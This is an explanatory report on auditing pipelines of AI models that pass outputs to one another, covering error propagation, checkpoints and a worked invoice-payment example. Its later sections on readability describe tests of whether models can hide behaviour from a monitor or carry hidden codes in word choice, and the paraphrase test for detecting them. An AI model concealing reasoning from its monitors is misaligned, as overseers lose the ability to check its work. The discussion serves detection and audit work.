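# Auditing AI pipelines in which models pass outputs to one another

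## What a pipeline of AI models is and what an audit of one asks

A pipeline of AI models is a system in which several models, often together with ordinary programs, work on a task by passing outputs to one another. For example, one model might extract the terms from a contract, another might use them to calculate a sum of money, and another might write a summary for whoever has to sign. Each model call or program is a component, or stage, of the pipeline, with its own input and output. A hand-off is when one component passes its output to another. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. Engineers often use "agent" to mean such a model together with its instructions and the tools it may use, such as a search engine or a database.

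An audit of a pipeline examines whether the system did what it should have and, if not, where it went wrong. The auditor is usually someone who did not build the system. A single model has one input and one output to compare, but a pipeline's final output depends on every hand-off before it, and the people who receive that output normally don't see any of those hand-offs.

### Common shapes

The simplest pipeline is a fixed chain, in which the program sets the order of the agents and they cannot change it. Microsoft's *Sequential orchestration*, a page of guidance for developers, describes a law firm where four agents draw up a contract one after another. The first agent picks a template to suit the contract type, the jurisdiction and the parties. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this arrangement "prompt chaining" and adds that a builder can put a programmed check between any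 two steps.

A chain can also branch. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) treats a pipeline as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows, and gives a code review as an example. One agent summarises a proposed change to a program, three others then review it at the same time for security, performance and style, and a fifth merges the reviews. No agent passes its output back to an earlier one.

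Many real systems contain loops. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a pair in which one model writes a draft and another accepts it or returns it with comments, until a draft passes or the pair reaches a set number of rounds. Loops are easier to audit after a run than they look, because the first draft, first review, second draft and so on form a chain in order of time.

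A pipeline with a coordinator and helpers is harder to diagram in advance. One model receives the task, decides how to divide it, gives the parts to other models and combines their results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works this way when it sends helpers to search a large codebase. Which helpers run, and when, depends on the task, so nobody knows the full graph until the run ends.

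A group that shares a memory has no coordinator. Its members read from and write to a common store, such as a database or a folder of files, and each acts on what it finds there. Anthropic gives the example of a research group in which separate models cover academic papers, industry reports, patents and news, and a discovery by one can immediately redirect the others. Builders also combine these patterns, for instance by using a coordinator for the whole task and a shared store for one part of it. The patterns are now ordinary engineering. In July 2026, Microsoft declared five of them stable for Python and .NET programmers, including the fixed chain and the manager-led team (*Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0*).

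Even when one capable model could do a whole task, builders may split it among several, mostly to keep each model's input short. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers tend to get worse as irrelevant material builds up. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support system in which each order lookup adds over 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of purchase history. A separate lookup model can read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Splitting also lets components run in parallel and lets the builder give each one a narrow set of instructions and tools, which helps because a model with twenty or more tools often has trouble picking the right one. However, in Anthropic's testing, systems of several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company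 advises builders to start with one agent and split only when a definite limit forces them to.

But keeping inputs short means leaving information out. At every hand-off, something, usually a model, selects what the next component receives, and that component cannot detect that anything is missing.

### A payment approved by mistake

A pipeline for supplier invoices might have four stages. Stage 1 extracts the terms from the supplier contract, stage 2 computes the amount due, stage 3 writes a risk summary, and stage 4 approves or refuses the payment. Only stage 1 receives the contract, and each later stage works from the previous stage's output.

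The contract makes €48,000 payable only after inspection of the goods, and nobody has inspected them yet. Stage 1 drops the condition.

| Stage | Input | Output | Right for that input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract terms | Contract: €48,000, payable only after inspection | €48,000 payable to the supplier | No, the condition is missing |
| 2. Compute sum due | €48,000 payable to the supplier | €48,000 due now, no conditions listed | Yes |
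| 3. Write risk summary | €48,000 due now, no conditions listed | Low risk: sum due, no open conditions | Yes |
| 4. Approve payment | Low risk: sum due, no open conditions | Payment of €48,000 approved | Yes |

Three of the four stages worked properly, but the money still goes out too early. The fault is an omission, so it produces no wrong figure or error message, and the risk summary reads well. The payment pipeline is currently the kind of chain Microsoft warns developers against, in which an early stage may produce poor output and no reasonable safeguard keeps later steps from building on it.

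### What passes between components

The stages in the payment pipeline exchange text, which is by far the most common arrangement. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, write that every deployed system of several language models communicates this way. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says more cautiously that "most systems" do. Neither paper gives a count. The main advantage of text for an auditor is that the exchange between the models also serves as an audit log, as Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*.

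Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count computer code and JSON as readable output. JSON is a plain format for data with named fields, and a stage like "extract terms" would probably produce it. They exclude words that serve as a cipher. For example, ordinary-looking sentences would not qualify if developers had trained the model to encode its internal numbers in them.

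Components can also pass on internal state, the arrays of numbers that a model computes while it runs. A language model splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which have a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list for each token, using information from earlier tokens. The list a layer produces is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a selection rule uses the scores to pick the next token. The model adds that token to the text and runs through the layers again to produce the next one.

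Even a small model's hidden states contain many numbers, which people cannot read directly. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model that Deng and colleagues use, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces about 43,000 of these numbers for each token.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information in such a model moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the token the model has just written, which a person can read. Long step-by-step reasoning therefore has to be written out as text at intervals, at least in a standard transformer.

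A layer draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism with the name attention. For every token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. As a formula:

attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q·K / √d) · V

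Here q is the query, K and V are the collected keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the model can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model has processed the prompt "Time flies" and the next token is "fast". With a cache, each layer computes a query, key and value only for "fast" and looks up the earlier keys and values, so the model doesn't have to process "Time flies" again.

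Engineers introduced the cache to save computing time, but it can also serve as a message. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) join one agent's cache to the cache of another agent's instructions, and the second agent continues from the combined cache without receiving any text from the first. Their method assumes that both agents run on the same underlying model. If stages 1 and 2 of the payment pipeline worked this way, stage 1 would have processed the whole contract, so its cache would contain keys and values computed from the words "only after inspection", whatever it went on to write. Stage 2 might or might not act on those words, and an auditor could not tell which from the hand-off, because it would contain no text.

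The remaining channel is shared memory, a store that several components read and write. It overlaps with the other two, since the store may hold either text or internal state. Examples include a folder of notes and the pool that Deng and colleagues study, where each model puts its internal state once for all the others to use. While a message in a chain has one sender and one receiver, an entry in a store has a writer and any number of later readers. Unless the system logs every read, an auditor may find the entry and still not know which components relied on it.

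### Inspect, bound, verify

Inspecting a pipeline means reading what passed between its components. This is done with the trace, which is the ordered record of what each component received, produced and did. A checkpoint is a point between two components where someone can read or test an intermediate result. The monitoring that most companies already have is a poor substitute for either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) observes that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing, and that the usual monitoring, which tracks speed and error rates, does not let engineers attribute a change in behaviour to its cause. Such monitoring would show no problem with the €48,000 run, because all four stages answered promptly and reported no errors.

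An auditor can't read everything that happens in a pipeline, and some of it has no readable form. The auditor can also bound it, which means working out a limit on what could have happened unseen. One kind of bound applies to a single run and limits how much computation could have taken place between two readable points. Another applies to many runs and limits how often the whole pipeline fails, given how often its parts fail. A bound gives less detail than a reading, but it also covers runs that no one has looked at. The buyer in the example would want to know how many contracts in a thousand lose a condition at stage 1, and how many of those lead to a premature payment.

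Verifying means showing that a stated property held, in one run or in every run of a certain kind. Someone has to state the property first, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. In the run that went wrong, the payment system followed the sensible-sounding rule "Stage 4 approves only payments that stage 3 has rated low risk." The buyer cares about a different property, that no payment goes out while a condition in the contract is still open, and checking it requires going back to the contract.

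All of this assumes that the auditor knows which models ran. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a company offering a model over the internet can change it without the customer doing anything. If the trace doesn't record which version of the model ran at stage 1, an auditor who tests that stage a month later may be testing a different model.

### What an auditor could see

Suppose the auditor of the €48,000 payment has only the final output, which approves paying that amount to the supplier. The output looks normal, and the amount matches the contract. An auditor who reads the contract closely will find the inspection clause and, on learning that no inspection took place, will know that the payment was wrong. But the auditor can't tell from the final output whether the pipeline lost the inspection condition early on or stage 4 had it and ignored it, and these two faults need different repairs.

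The auditor can learn much more from the outputs of all four stages. The condition is missing from every output, which points to stage 1. But the outputs are only indirect evidence of what each stage received. A program that converts contracts into plain text may have cut off the last page, in which case stage 1 accurately processed an incomplete copy. The auditor also cannot rule out, from the outputs alone, that stage 4 received the contract by some other route.

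The full trace resolves both doubts. It contains the text that stage 1 received, which includes the clause, and the exact inputs to stages 2, 3 and 4, which do not. The auditor can now say that the fault entered at stage 1 and that the other stages handled their inputs correctly. The trace may also show that the instructions to stage 1 ask for a supplier, an amount and a currency, and provide no field for conditions. In that case, the model followed its instructions and the builder made the mistake.

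If the instructions did ask for conditions, then the stage 1 model had the clause in its input and omitted it from its output. The auditor can tell from the trace where the omission happened, but not why. Explaining it would require examining the computation in the model's layers as it produces each token, which a record of hand-offs does not include.

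## How errors pass from one component to the next

The simplest estimate of how often a pipeline gets everything right multiplies the success rates of its stages. If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time, the whole run is right with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Twenty such stages give about 36%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the rule for N steps that each fail with probability ε:

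P(run is right) = (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

The upper limit holds because log(1 − ε) is never greater than −ε. The limit is useful for quick estimates because εN is the average number of errors per run. Ten stages with a 5% error rate each average half an error per run, so the limit is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, which is close to the exact figure.

The rule depends on two assumptions, and neither holds in real pipelines. The first is that the stages fail independently, so an error at one stage doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The second is that the final answer is right only if every stage was right, which means no later stage can correct an earlier error.

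### Shared errors and repairs

Suppose every stage of a ten-stage pipeline reads the same contract, and 5% of contracts are illegible scans. If all ten stages fail on those scans and on nothing else, each stage is right 95% of the time, and so is the whole pipeline. If instead every stage fails on the same 4% of contracts, and each also fails independently on about 1% of the rest, each stage is still right 95% of the time, but the whole pipeline is right about 86% of the time. If no two stages ever failed on the same run, half of all runs would go wrong, which is the worst result those rates allow.

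*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) multiplies the accuracies of ten items, each 90% accurate, to get about a 35% chance that all ten are correct. It treats this figure more as an aid to intuition than as a precise bound, and suggests that clustered errors can push the true chance lower. But if each stage's error rate stays fixed, clustering raises the chance of an error-free run, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. Each failed run is then likely to contain several errors.

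A version of the rule uses conditional probabilities and so doesn't require independence. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) multiplies the chance that stage 1 is right by the chance that stage 2 is right given that stage 1 was, and so on down the chain. To use this version, an auditor has to measure each stage on the outputs it actually receives from earlier stages. A stage that scores 95% on a test set with complete, tidy inputs may do much worse on a correct but thin summary.

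When models tend to make errors on the same inputs, more runs are error-free, but two common safeguards become less effective: having a second model review the first one's work and letting several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more often when both are wrong if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. A second model checking stage 1 of the payment pipeline might therefore skip the inspection clause, as the first one did.

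Repair also raises the success rate above the product of the stages' individual success rates. If later stages correct half of all errors, the effective error rate per stage falls from 5% to 2.5%, and a ten-stage pipeline succeeds about 78% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises this objection to a well-known argument that long outputs from language models must become unreliable. By that argument, a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token text correct only 37% of the time. In practice, models write several coherent pages, and later tokens often revise earlier interpretations. But a single model can draw on everything it has written so far to make such repairs, while a later stage in a pipeline may have only a short message from the stage before it.

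*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review papers, measured error rates in a staged pipeline. On one of the pipeline's two paths, the later judging step had a word-weighted error rate of 31% when the earlier steps' output was clean and 47% when it was flawed. Errors did pass downstream, but far from always. Only about 16% of the judging step's error words came from entries with an upstream flaw. The rest arose at the judging step from clean input.

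### What a hand-off leaves out

Stages 2 to 4 of the payment pipeline couldn't restore the inspection condition because none of them received the contract. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) planted no faults and measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses just because its later stages can't see the original task.

Each pipeline ran in two versions. In the strict version, the first stage read a maths problem and every later stage read only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every later stage also received the original problem, placed above its usual input. The model, stages, instructions and output length limit were the same in both versions. The "decomposition tax" is the full version's accuracy minus the strict version's, compared problem by problem. The same model also received each problem in a single call, as a reference point.

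The tests covered 21 open-weight models from nine organisations, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each test used 200 problems from either the GSM-Hard benchmark, a set of school word problems made harder, or MATH-500, a set of more advanced maths problems. In the main four-stage pipeline, the first stage listed the quantities and the question, the second set up the arithmetic, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format.

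The largest loss in the main set of tests was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's gemma-3-12B, which solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems in the full pipeline but 15.0% in the strict one. It solved 79.5% in a single call. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Of the 118 tests in the main set, 54 remained significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple testing. Newer models still lost accuracy. For example, gemma-4-12B lost 37.0 points, although it solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call.

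The full version is longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of each problem with blanks, keeping the layout and word count. This padding recovered none of the benefit on the three models tested, though they ran that control only on GSM-Hard. Showing half of the problem's words also recovered almost none of it.

#### Content, form and the receiver's freedom

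The team then varied the content of one hand-off by giving the sending stage one of two instructions. One was to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The other added "every relationship stated between them". For example, suppose Ann has three times as many coins as Ben and together they have 40. A list of the numbers 3 and 40, with the question of how many coins Ann has, contains every quantity, but the next stage can't solve the problem without "times as many" and "together".

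They varied the form as well, by having the stage write either a structured list or plain prose. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in a three-stage pipeline, the four combinations gave these losses in percentage points:

| What the sending stage passed on | In prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Changing one stage's instruction moved the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points. When the output had to be a list, asking for the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500. Prose also reduced the loss on average, but not for every model. On GSM-Hard, the choice between a list and prose made almost no difference for three of the four models, so the advice to keep relationships is better supported than the advice to write prose.

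The third factor was whether the receiving stage could reason before answering. One version told it to "Output only the expression(s) to compute," while the other had it reason step by step first. The loss was larger with the restricted receiver for 10 of 11 models on each benchmark, possibly because a stage that can reason sometimes reconstructs what the message left out.

Bu and colleagues also tested a stronger rule, that only restricted receivers lose accuracy. They wrote down the rule's predictions before running two new pipelines, and the rule failed. In one of these pipelines, gemma-3-12B gained 46 points when the freely reasoning stage saw the problem again and only 9 when the restricted stage did. A builder therefore can't tell from the instructions which stage is losing accuracy. The team instead shows the problem to one stage at a time and measures how much accuracy returns.

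Bu and colleagues tested which stage should see the problem again when only one can, using a pipeline whose second hand-off lost information. Although later stages depend on earlier ones, showing the problem to the stage after that hand-off worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier stage did slightly worse than changing nothing. For gemma-3-12B, this lowered the score by 2.5 points, while showing it to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points available.

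By analogy, an instruction to list the supplier, amount and currency is a condensing list, and stage 2 of the payment pipeline is the first stage that needs to be given the contract again. This analogy goes beyond the evidence, because both benchmarks are mathematical. On one non-mathematical task, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. The strict pipeline is also more restrictive than many real designs, since it withholds the outputs of earlier stages as well as the problem. Even with the problem restored at every stage, the pipelines usually did worse than a single call. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, restoring the problem recovered a median of 63% of the gap.

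#### When the first stage makes a real mistake

In a companion study, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 120 GSM-Hard problems, adding a bogus step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output on every problem. Under the product rule, accuracy should have dropped to zero. Instead, the models kept between 23% and 67% of the accuracy they had without the fault in the strict pipeline, and between 69% and 96% when the three later stages could all see the problem. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest figure in each range, but it solved only 20% of the problems in the strict pipeline even without a fault, so it had little accuracy to lose.

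Most of the recovery came from showing the problem to the first stage after the fault. On Qwen3-14B, doing this for that stage alone raised the retained share from 37% to 76%, using about 60 extra tokens per problem, and showing the problem to more stages added nothing. Passing on the full message history was a poor substitute because the history includes the faulty message.

The study also added an inspector, a model that reviews the others' work. An inspector given the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points more than one without it. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. A reviewer added after stage 3 of the payment pipeline would have the same limitation if it were given only the risk summary. Bu and colleagues class the inspector result as exploratory. They fixed their analysis plan for the main comparison only after seeing the accuracy figures,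 so that comparison is weaker evidence than a fully pre-registered test.

### Valid output from bad evidence

Builders often automatically check the format of hand-offs. A program tests whether the output parses, for example as valid JSON, and contains the required fields. "€48,000 due now, no conditions listed" can pass such a test even if it is wrong. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (August 2026), Rahman tested whether format-check results rise and fall with the quality of the underlying evidence.

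He took 60 cases based on a US government database of consumer complaints about financial companies. Each case came in a clean version and three damaged ones. In the first damaged version, compression had removed details. The second lacked required evidence but contained no contradiction that would reveal the gap. The third contained conflicting or distracting evidence. One model, GLM-5.2, handled every version in three stages: a decision, an audit of the evidence and the decision, and an escalation stage meant to recover from problems. Of the 720 calls, 713 left usable records.

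| Evidence | Decisions that parsed | Audits that parsed | Escalations that parsed | Successful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | All that parsed |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | None |
| Pieces missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | None |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | None |

At every stage, damaged evidence led to more outputs that parsed, but none that succeeded. For the cases with missing pieces, the increase in parsing was small enough that it could be due to chance. Nobody knows why the format improved. Rahman suggests that compressed or incomplete evidence may leave less to express in the required fields, but the experiment did not test this. Outputs based on damaged evidence can still parse because a format check covers only the structure of the output, not the evidence used to produce it.

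The audit stage set the field for degraded evidence to "true" in all 141 damaged cases where its output parsed, but six of those audits also carried a flag for false assurance. None of the 112 readable escalation outputs for damaged cases counted as recovered. A stage can detect that evidence is missing and still have no way to get it. The experiment did not try fetching the missing evidence, using another model or asking a person.

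These results are weaker than their round numbers make them look. The scores came from the model's own output fields, and no person checked them. An output counted as successful only if it parsed and contained a positive judgement of validity, so a stage that correctly reported inadequate evidence could count as a failure. Perfect detection and zero success would then partly measure the same behaviour. The clean cases parsed only about half the time, which left unusual room for improvement. The results also come from a single run of one model. They show that scores on a format check can improve while the evidence gets worse, but not how often this happens in working systems.

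About 11% of the clean cases should get through every stage by the product rule, which multiplies the three clean success rates. But 17 of 60 did, or 28%, so the failures fell on the same cases more often than they would if they were independent.

### What present audits cover

Testing a single stage or checking only the final output would not have located these losses. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most current audits of AI systems do one or the other. Audits of a foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath a product, mostly measure its abilities on standard tests. Audits of a component, such as a safety filter, usually change that component and keep the rest fixed. Audits of a finished application examine its outputs and treat the inside as a black box. A component test can miss behaviour that appears only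 when components are combined, while a black-box test may detect that behaviour without showing where it came from.

One hypothetical example is a workplace mental health chatbot. A user writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service reads the combination as a mental health crisis. The language model then responds as if to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report, though the user may only have had a stressful afternoon. Each component could still pass its own test. Neumann and Singh used an earlier, simpler version of this example in *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), where they described audits as "missing the middle" between the model and the application.

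Neumann and Singh also explain why the problem is hard to fix. Different companies control different components, and each usually sees only its own. Components can feed back into one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. The sequence of components may change from one request to the next, especially when a model chooses its own tools. They call for audits that follow data across component and company boundaries, in addition to tests of the model.

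Neumann and Singh support their argument with only a brief survey of the literature. They run no experiment and do not count how many failures existing audits miss. The Decomposition Tax supplies some of the missing evidence. A first stage that lists quantities, as instructed, would pass a test of that instruction, and a black-box test of gemma-3-12B would show 15% accuracy but not which stage was at fault. The study found the faulty stage by changing what one stage at a time could see. Testing parts one by one misses far more interactions when the tester uses artificial inputs than when each part receives what the pipeline actually sends it. Testing with these real inputs is also the starting point for tracing a fault to its stage.

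In the scoping review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026), Davis, Martin and Moon mapped the literature without pooling its results. They looked for audits that examine how AI systems fit together, which they call system integration audits. The term is rare in writing about AI, so they searched six databases for words such as "algorithmic" or "machine learning" close to "audit", then narrowed the results by hand. They added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 to screen, including 1,443 duplicates. At least two reviewers voted on each document, and 58 remained.

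The review sorts integration into three sites:

- Inter-component integration joins parts within one AI system. An audit might examine whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output.
- System-environment integration joins one system to its surroundings, for instance when doctors use a hospital's diagnostic tool to decide whom to treat first.
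- Multi-system integration joins two or more AI systems. A commercial language model might summarise patient records for a separate model that predicts clinical risk.

The review found the least on the multi-system case, which is the closest to the payment pipeline. Audits in this case usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's product separately, and suppliers and customers rarely worked together to trace what passed between them. Only 29.3% of the documents were about general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems.

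Even in this selected group, few audits measured anything specific to integration. Technical performance was the most common quality, appearing in 69.0% of the documents, and most evaluations of it looked at the model. Compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work together, appeared in 10.3%. Completeness, meaning whether a process contains all the pieces it needs, appeared in 8.6% and comes closest to a check for the lost inspection clause. Of the documents, 65.5% proposed or described an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

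These counts describe publications, not how many companies audit their hand-offs or how well they do it. The 4,259 results of the broad search include duplicates and material that was not about auditing AI, so 58 out of 4,259 (about 1%) is not the share of AI audits that consider integration. Davis and colleagues warn that academic databases may under-represent work from industry and community groups. Their searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses most of the auditing work of 2025 and 2026.

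## Where intermediate results can be checked

A hand-off works as a checkpoint when people can read it, the system keeps a copy, and the next component works from it. Even a readable, accurate log is useless as a checkpoint if the next component worked from something else.

Suppose stage 1 of the payment pipeline writes "€48,000 to the supplier, payable after inspection" in the log, but sends stage 2 a data record with fields only for supplier, amount and currency. An auditor who reads the log will see the inspection condition, conclude that stage 1 did its job, and look for the fault in stage 2, which never received the condition. A builder can easily create this situation by asking a model to summarise its work for reviewers. It also arises when stage 1 passes on its KV cache along with text, since the auditor reads the text while stage 2 may be using the cache.

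As a precaution, the auditor can record each input when the next component receives it, instead of relying on the sender's record of what it sent. The auditor can also change the recorded result and run the next stage again. If the auditor replaces €48,000 with €1 and stage 2 still reports €48,000, stage 2 must be getting the figure from somewhere else. If the answer changes, stage 2 uses the recorded result, though it may also use other information.

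The version someone checked can also differ from the version the next stage uses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of tests that passed on a version of the code "three merges old". If stage 1 runs again after someone has checked its output, the check no longer covers what stage 2 receives.

Many systems don't keep a copy of intermediate results. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), records of deployed agents often omit or poorly represent failed attempts, retries, approvals and hand-offs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that planning and discussion are spread over several agents, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision.

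### What counts as readable

Anyone can read an intermediate result such as "€48,000 payable to the supplier". It is harder to decide whether a person can read long model-written reasoning, text that has become strange during training, or internal numbers that a tool has turned into words. Readability has no precise technical definition, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge it.

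One way to check an intermediate result is to see whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that output alone. The tester needs runs where they already know the right answer. For example, the tester can add a hint to the prompt in some runs and ask the reader which runs had it. The tester can also ask the reader which steps led to a correct answer on a hard question, or ask them to predict some property of the final response. Language models usually stand in for human readers because they are faster.

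A reader may be unable to answer a question about a readable output because the output omits the answer. Stage 1's output, for example, doesn't say whether the payment depends on a condition. A fairer and harsher test therefore uses only questions whose answers must be in the text. Testers pick tasks that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, then try to get it to hide some behaviour from a monitor while still solving the task. Models have struggled to do this, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training for the purpose would succeed, because a transformer can in theory hide computation in its text undetectably.

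The other way to judge whether an output is readable is to look at how training shaped it. A model trained to imitate human writing, or to write things people rate highly, should use words roughly as people do. This is less certain when training also rewards something else. For example, developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct final answers, which pushes the written reasoning towards whatever helps the model reach them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still much weaker than that of the original training on human text, but that far more of it could make the reasoning less readable. No part of training pushes a transformer's internal state to resemble language, so it fails this test.

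Both tests concern the content of an intermediate result, and passing them doesn't guarantee that people can follow how the model reached it. For example, text diffusion models repeatedly revise a whole passage instead of writing it one word at a time. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model changed its best guess but not why.

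#### Natural-language-rooted outputs

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the training-history idea into a stricter rule. They needed a way to mark readable points so that they could measure the computation between them, which goes by the name opaque serial depth. They call an output "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

- The model started from training on human-understandable material and initially produced samples of that kind of material at this point.
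- The output consists only of tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from a few with a meaning someone has assigned, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

These conditions imply that training must not treat the output as a continuous quantity and adjust it in small steps to make it more useful to later layers, because such adjustments may not correspond to anything a person would understand.

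Auditors can check ordinary written reasoning, even if reinforcement learning has left it garbled, because its tokens originally had meanings in human text. They can't check COCONUT's intermediate results in the same way, because the model feeds its last hidden state directly back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Each step therefore passes on a list of numbers that never had a meaning in human text.

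Sheffield and colleagues deliberately let garbled text pass the rule, so that a company can apply the rule before training a model, knowing only the model's design and training plan. For an auditor, this means the rule classifies the channel rather than the message. A hand-off rooted in natural language may still be hard to understand, and only the question test will reveal that.

The two groups disagree about whether token superpositions are interpretable. In a token superposition, a model passes on a blend of several candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as interpretable because it is made of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. They also cite a finding that only a few of the possible lines of reasoning matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends did not appear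 in the model's original training. An auditor who reports that a pipeline has a readable checkpoint should therefore state which rule they used.

### The paraphrase test

A model can rely on something in readable-looking text that people don't see. Roger (2025), as described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, tested for this by replacing a model's written reasoning with a paraphrase. Performance should stay the same if the model uses only the meaning, but if it uses a code hidden in the choice of words, the paraphrase will probably destroy that code and lower performance.

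In the payment pipeline, the tester could replace "€48,000 due now, no conditions listed" with "The full forty-eight thousand euros is payable immediately, and the record shows no conditions". Stage 3 should still write a low-risk summary.

Performance can drop even when there is no hidden code, because the paraphrased wording may be unlike the text the model usually receives. To reduce this problem, Roger gave the model a little extra training on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning before comparing results. In a pipeline, the next stage may also be a program that expects a particular format, and a free paraphrase would break it even if the original text contained no hidden code.

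An unchanged result after paraphrasing doesn't rule out a hidden code either, because the code could be carried by something the paraphrase preserves, such as the order of the facts. The test also requires converting the paraphrase back into the form the next component receives, which may be impossible when components pass internal state. It can't detect omissions, because a faithful paraphrase of stage 1's output would also leave out the inspection clause.

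### Six kinds of check

The checks a builder can attach to a checkpoint range from almost free to expensive. This table orders them only approximately by cost, since a long calculation can cost more than a short model call.

| Check | What it would do in the payment pipeline | Would it catch the missing clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Test that stage 1's output parses and has the required fields | Only if the format requires a field for conditions and the model leaves it empty |
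| Recomputation by a program | Recalculate the sum from stage 2's input | No, the sum is correct |
| Comparison with the source | Compare stage 1's output with the contract | Yes, if it looks for contract terms missing from the output |
| Independent re-derivation | Have another model extract the terms from the contract without seeing the first answer | Yes, unless it drops the same clause |
| Judgement by a second model | Ask another model whether stage 1's output is right | Possibly, if it also receives the contract |
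| Human sampling | Have a person review some of the runs | Yes, if this run is in the sample and the person reads the contract |

A required field for conditions is easy to add and worth having, but the model could fill it with "none". The output would then pass the format check and still be wrong, as in Rahman's experiment.

The direction of a comparison with the source affects which errors it can find. A program that starts from the output can confirm that €48,000 and the supplier's name both appear in the contract. The check passes because everything in the output has support. To find the omission, the check has to start from the contract and test whether each of its terms appears in the output. A crude program could search the contract for phrases such as "only after", "subject to" and "provided that", and require stage 1 to account for each one. It would miss conditions in unusual wording,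 which a model or a person might recognise.

A second model can check an intermediate result by judging it or by deriving it again from the same input. A model that sees the first answer may accept it too readily. A model that starts afresh avoids that problem but may still make the same mistake, because models tend to err on the same inputs. Someone also has to compare the two extractions and decide which is right.

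Human review is reliable for the runs it covers, but a sample is better at estimating how often a fault occurs than at stopping a particular payment. If the buyer reviews 5% of runs at random, the €48,000 payment has a 95% chance of escaping review. If stage 1 drops a condition in a share p of contracts, and the reviewer always notices, the chance of finding at least one case among n reviewed runs is

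P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of runs contain an error, a random sample of 100 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Reviewing the riskiest runs first improves these odds if there is a way to identify them.

### A verifier for each agent

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) presents an early design for choosing which intermediate results people should check. People first write a registry that gives each agent a role, an expected input and an expected output. A planning model then divides a maths problem among those agents. For instance, one agent picks out the numbers in the question, another subtracts, and another multiplies. A verifier judges each agent's output separately.

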